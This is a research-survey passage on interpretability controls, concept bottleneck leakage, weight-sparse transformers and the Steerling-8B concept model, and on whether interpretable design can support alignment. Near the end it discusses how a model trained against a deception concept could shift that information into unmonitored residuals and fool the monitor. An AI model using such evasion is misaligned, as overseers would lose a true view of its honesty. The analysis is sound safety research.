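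Hewitt and Liang's control tasks give every word a random tag. Since reading TPRN's roles requires no trained probe, a simpler version would shuffle the real categories among the words and repeat the search for the best match, with the same freedom to choose thresholds and join categories. This takes little compute, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that 20 random repetitions are enough for a test at the usual 5% level, because the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21, or 0.048.

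Some roles may follow position instead of vocabulary, as two of the caption clusters read by hand do. Testing such roles requires a different shuffle. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles labels only among internal states at the same position in a chain of reasoning. All 50 of its main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, so position alone could not explain their success.

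Tests with random labels can also mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting a language model scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. This small gap made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone.

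Comparing a trained network with an untrained one is the most direct test of whether learning matters. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. The paper reports a similar result for the language model BERT with random weights, where some components correlate with the sentiment of film reviews. Correcting for the number of comparisons removes such correlations, but it leaves effects that are well above chance yet no larger than in a random network.

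In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a linear probe tagged 96.6% of words correctly from the second layer of ELMo, a trained language model, and 96.3% from an untrained network given the same word vectors. The two differed clearly only in selectivity, the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on random ones, which was 31.4 points for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained network.

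### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Researchers have applied several of these controls to sparse autoencoders, which express a model's internal vectors as sums of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. As in TPRN, the entries have no meaning until somebody names them. Usually one language model describes an entry from examples, and a model then uses the description to predict where the entry is active in other examples. This automates scoring on new data and, to some extent, blind rating.

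In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models of several sizes and on copies with random weights. In many settings, descriptions of entries from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained models. Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred. A high score may therefore require little more than a consistent vector for each word.

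The trained models did differ from the random ones in a way the scores did not reflect. Entries from random models mostly responded to one word or a few, while those from trained models became less tied to particular words in later layers. Heap and colleagues do not claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing extra in trained models. The gap in scores was also wider for small models, and they cite earlier studies in which trained one-layer transformers and trained chess networks clearly beat random ones. TPRN is small by current standards, so a trained TPRN might well outscore a random one in the same control.

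In a follow-up, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a trained language model but let the dictionary's entries move only slightly from their random starting directions. Interpretability was 0.87, only a little below the 0.90 with ordinary training. Success at editing facts, such as the country a city is in, was 0.73, compared with 0.72 with ordinary training. When the researchers fixed the entries completely, the editing score dropped to between 0.57 and 0.62.

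The editing result is also a reason for caution about causal tests, although it applies less to McCoy and colleagues' edits, because Korznikov and colleagues' test learns which entries to change and DISCOVER does not. Dictionary size also matters. One of Korznikov and colleagues' dictionaries had 73,728 entries, and they point out that with tens of thousands of entries, some will match a concept by chance. TPRN has only 20 roles and 100 fillers, which leaves much less room for chance matches. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not as a verdict on the method.

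Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, repeated the automatic naming test five times on one dictionary and got nearly the same score each time, about 0.84. Chanin could not check whether this score measures the right thing, because the artificial data with known right answers contains no language. Two other standard measures got worse as the dictionaries trained for longer. On several measures, training from three random starts favoured a different design each time.

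### What explicit-binding papers have done

Palangi and colleagues report none of the five controls for TPRN. Huang and colleagues came closest to scoring on new data. They found their two-way split of TPGN's unbinding vectors in captions of training images and checked it on captions of test images. Jiang and colleagues compared their probes with probes on an ordinary transformer, but that transformer had also been trained. Blind raters and untrained copies seem to be missing from this literature, although a less prominent paper may have used them.

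Timing explains some of this, since Hewitt and Liang published their control tasks two years after the TPRN paper. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses, but Palangi and colleagues present their analysis as a test of a hypothesis.

For the untrained control, an analyst could keep the GloVe vectors, set TPRN's other weights at random, and search the resulting roles for grammatical categories as freely as Palangi and colleagues did. If many such networks contained a role as close to "determiner" as role 9, the word vectors and the search would explain the match. The name would describe something TPRN had learned if almost none of the random networks contained such a role.

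## Interpretability by design as an alignment strategy

Even if role 9 does mean "determiner", this alone would not show whether a system is safe, though it could help as part of a longer argument. *Interpretable Intelligence* (Adebayo, 2024) gives a general version of that argument. It argues that taking trained models apart has produced plausible explanations but not systems that people can reliably steer, so developers should build models to be understandable from the start. Adebayo heads Guide Labs, which builds interpretable language models, and so has an interest in this conclusion.

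As a strategy for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, the argument needs five premises:

1. If people can read a system's parts, they can check it for unwanted goals or reasoning.
2. Architecture can make the parts readable.
3. The reading stays true on new inputs and after further training.
4. The readable parts carry the computation that matters for safety.
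5. The system is capable enough for people to use it.

All five have to be true of the same system. The designs that exist so far satisfy different parts of the list.

### What roles and fillers can show

Explicit-binding networks are mainly a test of whether architecture can make a network's parts readable. TPRN's roles are only partly readable because most have no name. The meanings are clearer in TP-N2F and Soft TPR, where the output format or the training signal supplies them.

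There is less evidence on whether an interpretation of a role remains accurate. Nothing in TPRN keeps a role vector's meaning matched to its label, so role 9 could change meaning if the network were trained on another task. TPRN lost only a few points of accuracy, but it is a small network that answers questions by selecting a span of text.

The roles provide almost no evidence about goals. A grammatical role describes how a sentence uses a word. In "The assistant deleted the logs", "assistant" is the subject whether the sentence is a confession, a line from a novel or a false accusation. A network that learned grammatical roles perfectly would assign the same roles in all three cases.

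TPRN's readable layer also comes early, so a flaw could arise entirely in the ordinary layers that follow. For example, the network could be biased toward the first person named in a passage even if the readable layer gave every word the correct role.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

In a concept bottleneck model, people choose what the parts mean before training. A bird classifier of this kind first scores an image on concepts such as "black wings" and then predicts the species from those scores. People label the training images with the concepts, so nobody has to work out afterwards what each score means.

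A concept score can carry more information than its name suggests, which researchers call leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls a representation sufficient for a concept if it keeps all the information about that concept, and minimal if it keeps nothing else. Training a network to predict "black wings" rewards sufficiency but not minimality.

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated leakage with images of handwritten digits. One network scored each image on two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". A second network used only these scores to predict whether the digit was odd or even. The images included no fours or fives, so the true answer to both concept questions was always no. The second network should therefore have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the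 time.

The scores carry extra information because they are numbers between 0 and 1 instead of a plain yes or no. A score depends on how far an image lies from the network's boundary between fours and other digits, and digits of different shapes tend to lie at different distances. Suppose a typical 7 scored 0.04 on "is a four" and a typical 0 scored 0.001. Both scores mean "not a four", but the second network can use the difference to tell the digits apart. The first network was trained without the odd-or-even task, so this information leaked even though nothing in its training rewarded passing on the answer.

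TPRN's role weights are graded in the same way. One word might have a weight of 0.93 on role 9 and another 0.97. An analyst would label both words as determiners, but later layers could respond to the difference.

Two obvious remedies don't fully work. One is to round the scores to yes or no, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together capture more about simple images than one might expect. The other is to give the network some unlabelled concepts to hold information that the labelled ones don't cover. They tested this on the task of saying whether at least two of three independent yes-or-no properties were true.

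Two of the three properties determine the answer when they agree but not when they differ, so a network with information about only those two can reach an AUC of at most 0.875. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half.) A bottleneck with only two labelled concepts reached 0.999, so its two scores must have carried information about the third property. Adding an unlabelled concept did not stop this leakage, and the new concept did not consistently match the missing property.

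### Can leakage be harmless?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. For instance, if nobody labelled "scales", a classifier that uses only the labelled concepts may be unable to recognise reptiles.

The main experiment used photographs of birds and 22 labelled concepts. A bottleneck designed to prevent leakage identified 47.61% of the birds correctly. A second model, with 500 unlabelled activations alongside the 22 concepts, identified 73.31%. Its training added a penalty for wrong answers when the experimenter replaced its concept scores with the true values. This taught it to respond properly to corrections, and correcting concepts improved its accuracy more than the first model's.

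The two models also used the concepts in similar ways. On average, they shared 4.31 of their five most heavily weighted inputs for each species, compared with 4.45 for two separately trained copies of the non-leaky model. Without the extra penalty, the overlap for the leaky model was only 2.01.

This is a good argument for using leaky models to classify birds. An expert can correct "black wings" and get a better answer, and a partial explanation is better than an inaccurate model. But someone checking a system for unwanted goals is looking for things that may not be on the list. The 25.7-point difference in accuracy suggests how much useful information the 22 names leave out, and a monitor that reads only those names would miss it. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that some safety concerns are legitimate, including that a model will rely on accidental patterns, and does not try to rebut them because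 they apply to neural networks in general.

Low leakage does not guarantee that a model uses its concepts to predict the answer, either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage in one run of each of four concept-based designs. The standard bottleneck scored 0.0523 for task leakage, and the best design scored 0.0017. But the best design predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so its concepts can stay free of extra information about the task.

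### Weight-sparse transformers

A different approach simplifies the whole network instead of adding a readable layer. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero. In the sparsest, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. Each neuron therefore has few connections, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many neurons.

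The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The models could still do a task when the researchers froze everything outside its circuit at average values, but performance fell sharply when they froze the circuit instead.

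The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string. Gao and colleagues could follow the whole calculation, whereas someone analyzing TPRN can read the bindings but not the steps that turn them into an answer.

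Another circuit supports the premise about new inputs. To decide whether to close one bracket or two, a model detects opening brackets and averages the signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close too few brackets. When they tested this, the model made the predicted mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A safety check needs this kind of result, because the researchers used the circuit to predict a failure before seeing it.

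One of the models also had to bind a variable to its type, which is close to the problem that roles and fillers address. Gao and colleagues believe the model uses two attention heads to do this. In code such as `current = set()`, one head copies the name "current" to the position of `set()`. When "current" appears again, the other head uses the name to find that position and retrieve the type. This circuit was harder to untangle than the one for strings.

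The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability, and they do not expect the method to produce frontier models. Reading the circuits is also slow. It took about a day of a researcher's time for each of three tasks, which they chose because the circuits looked simple.

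Later work strengthens the claim that weight-sparse models are readable but does not remove the tradeoff involved. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights make sense individually, far more than in ordinary models.

Gao and colleagues suggest using sparse models to study ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges", linear maps (with a simple filter in one direction) that translate between its internal states and those of an ordinary model. In one test, they changed the sparse model's representation of a quotation mark from double to single and carried the change across a bridge, which made the ordinary model much more likely to write a single mark. They propose training such a sparse model on a narrow set of tasks, such as those involving deception or goal-seeking, to help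 show that a system is safe. Their tests involved only quotation marks and line endings, so it is unclear whether the bridges would work for deception.

### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs has applied interpretability by design to a much larger language model, with eight billion parameters. *Steerling-8B* (2026) describes it as the first inherently interpretable language model. The model has about 33,000 named concepts, which it learned from labels, and about 100,000 "discovered" concepts, which it learned without them. The named concepts include topics, tones and purposes of text.

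*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the company's technical paper, describes how they work. An ordinary transformer produces a vector h at each position. Just before the model chooses a word, a concept layer splits this vector into three parts:

```
h = k + u + e
```

Here k is a weighted sum of the named concepts' vectors, u is the corresponding sum for the discovered concepts, and e is the residual. The step from h to the word scores is linear, so each word's score is also the sum of three parts. An analyst can calculate exactly how much the concept "legal writing", for example, added to the score for "plaintiff".

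This exactness means little by itself, because the residual is defined as h − k − u and the sum would be correct even with random concept vectors. TPGN had a similar problem, since any matrix is a sum of outer products. Guide Labs is aware that the residual could carry most of the information, so its training method penalises large residuals and sometimes removes part of the residual.

The company measures success by the share of a word's score that comes from concepts:

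```
(|k part| + |u part|) / (|k part| + |u part| + |e part|)
```

This share averages 0.893 in the final model, but it includes the discovered concepts, which have no names in advance. If named concepts, discovered concepts and the residual contributed 1, 8 and 1 to a score, the share would be 0.9 even though named concepts supplied only a tenth of the score. Because the share uses absolute values, it can also hide cancellation. With contributions of 5, −5 and 1, the share would be 0.91, but the concepts would cancel and the entire score would come from the residual. Guide Labs found that removing the residual changed little on several benchmarks, which suggests that such cancellation is not common.

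The paper reports how the concepts changed during later stages of training:

| Measure | Pretraining | Mid-training | Instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of word scores from concepts | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Fit between concept names and the words they promote (1 to 5) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |
| Overlap of named and discovered concepts (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |

Two of the measures improved slightly, which gives some support to the premise that a reading survives further training. But the overlap rose by 85% during instruction training, even though the training still penalised it. More overlap means the discovered concepts carry more of the information that should belong to the named ones. The figures also don't cover further training without the penalties, which anyone with a copy of the model's weights could do.

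Steerling's design has far smaller drawbacks than sparse weights. The concept layer accounts for about 4% of its parameters, and in experiments with smaller models the loss in performance did not grow with scale. Before instruction training, Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 57.8% for six open models of similar size. After instruction training, it averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 45.4% for five such models. The other models had used two to 16 times as much computation, which may explain much of the difference. Steerling is usable but performs well below the strongest models of 2026.

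### Concepts in the text and aims in the system

Guide Labs says that developers could replace thousands of safety training examples with concept control. This approach seems more promising for unwanted topics than for unwanted aims. To suppress a concept, it pushes the model's internal vectors away from the concept and lowers the scores of associated words. This could reduce talk about weapons, but it may not prevent deception, because a deceptive answer can use the same words as an honest one.

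The concept labels have the same limitation. Guide Labs trained a separate model to label passages from their text alone, so a lie and an honest mistake in the same words would get the same labels. Concept training therefore does not train Steerling to represent the difference, much as TPRN is not trained to distinguish a confession from a false accusation.

The company's guarantee covers specific questions, such as how much a concept contributed to a word. It does not claim that the whole model is understandable, and h still comes from an ordinary transformer. TPRN's readable layer is near the input and Steerling's is just before the output, but most of the computation in both models happens outside that layer.

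A pseudonymous LessWrong author calls *Steerling-8B*'s concept training an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model on the same signal that people use to inspect it. The author worries that the model could look interpretable even though its concepts have no causal effect on its decisions.

This criticism seems too strong, because the concepts feed directly into the word scores and changing one changes the output. But it would apply if a developer found a concept for deception and trained the model to keep it low. The model could do this by moving the information into the discovered concepts or the residual instead of becoming more honest. The monitor would then show an improvement whether or not the model's honesty had improved.

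### Recovering roles from ordinary models

Instead of building networks with explicit binding, researchers can look for role-filler structure in ordinary language models. McCoy and colleagues found such structure, and their edits to GPT-OSS suggest that the model uses it. Zhang and McCoy argue that the same structure explains why several common interpretability methods work.

Researchers took sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", built from 77 occupations and five verbs, and assigned each one three roles (subject, verb and object). They then fitted a linearly transformed tensor product representation to the vectors of six models. The fit (R²) was above 0.90 for three embedding models, which are designed to summarise a text in one vector, and above 0.60 for three language models, where they analysed the vector for the full stop. They suggest that the language models' fit was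 lower because those vectors were not trained to summarise a sentence.

From a fitted TPR, they could build a linear probe for the subject without training a classifier:

1. Use an approximate inverse of the linear transformation to turn the model's vector back into a table of role-filler pairs.
2. Unbind the subject role, which gives an estimate of the filler vector.
3. Compare this estimate with the vector for each word and choose the best match.

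Each step is linear, so a single matrix can do all three. These probes were about as accurate as trained ones. The same filler vectors worked for the subject and the object, which suggests that two seemingly unrelated probes can depend on a shared representation of the word.

Zhang and McCoy built sparse autoencoders in a similar way, with one dictionary entry for each role-filler pair. That makes 77 + 5 + 77 = 159 possible entries for these sentences. A standard autoencoder treats "actor as subject" and "actor as object" as separate entries, whereas the TPR shows what they have in common. The researchers measured quality by how often an entry was more active when its pair was present than when it was absent. For the embedding model ModernBERT, the TPR version scored 99.77% and an ordinary autoencoder 72.52%. An autoencoder trained with labels, which is a fairer comparison because the TPR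 also uses labels, scored 99.99%.

They also reproduced activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal state with the corresponding part from another input. They used the TPR to predict the difference between "actor" and "linguist" as the subject, instead of running the model on both sentences. In all three language models, the effects across layers and word positions correlated with those of ordinary patching at 0.9998 or higher.

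These results weaken the case for building the binding operation into the architecture. If ordinary models already have roles and fillers, developers could keep their existing architectures and identify the roles after training.

However, an R² of 0.60 leaves as much as 40% of the variation unexplained, even for these very simple sentences. The unexplained part may be unimportant, since substitution accuracy averaged 99.97% in small networks that copied or reversed lists, even though their average R² was 0.94. But that test requires knowing the right output, so someone looking for an unexpected goal cannot use it to check the unexplained part.

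Zhang and McCoy also specified the roles by hand and used sentences with a fixed form, in which the subject is always the second word. They wanted to study how models store information, so they needed to know in advance what information was there. Someone running a safety check has to find that out first.

### What explicit binding could still add

The best argument for explicit binding is based on Guide Labs' criticism of post hoc methods, which is that nothing in ordinary training ties an analyst's description to the parts a model uses. Two models with the same accuracy can also work differently inside. In TPRN, at least, the later layers receive information about the words only through the bindings, whereas a TPR fitted after training leaves part of the original vector unexplained.

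This defence is stronger if the designers also fix what the roles mean, because the meanings could otherwise change between training runs. But a role with a fixed name can still carry other information, as leakage shows.

Binding might also help with the premise about goals. Suppose a model reads that the user wants to delete some logs and the assistant wants to keep them. As with "Jay saw Kay", adding up the concepts would not record who wants what. Steerling's named part, k, is a weighted sum of concepts, so it can record this only if the weights or some of the concepts happen to capture the combination. A monitor would need to know who wants what to distinguish a system reading about a deceiver from one planning to deceive.

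An explicit-binding network could have separate roles for what the user wants, what a character in a story wants and what the system itself is trying to do. None of the networks described here has such roles. To train the third role with labels, developers would need examples in which they already knew the system's real aims, which are what the role is meant to reveal. They could perhaps start with small networks deliberately trained to have unwanted goals, but would then have to test whether the role was still accurate for goals that nobody had put there on purpose.
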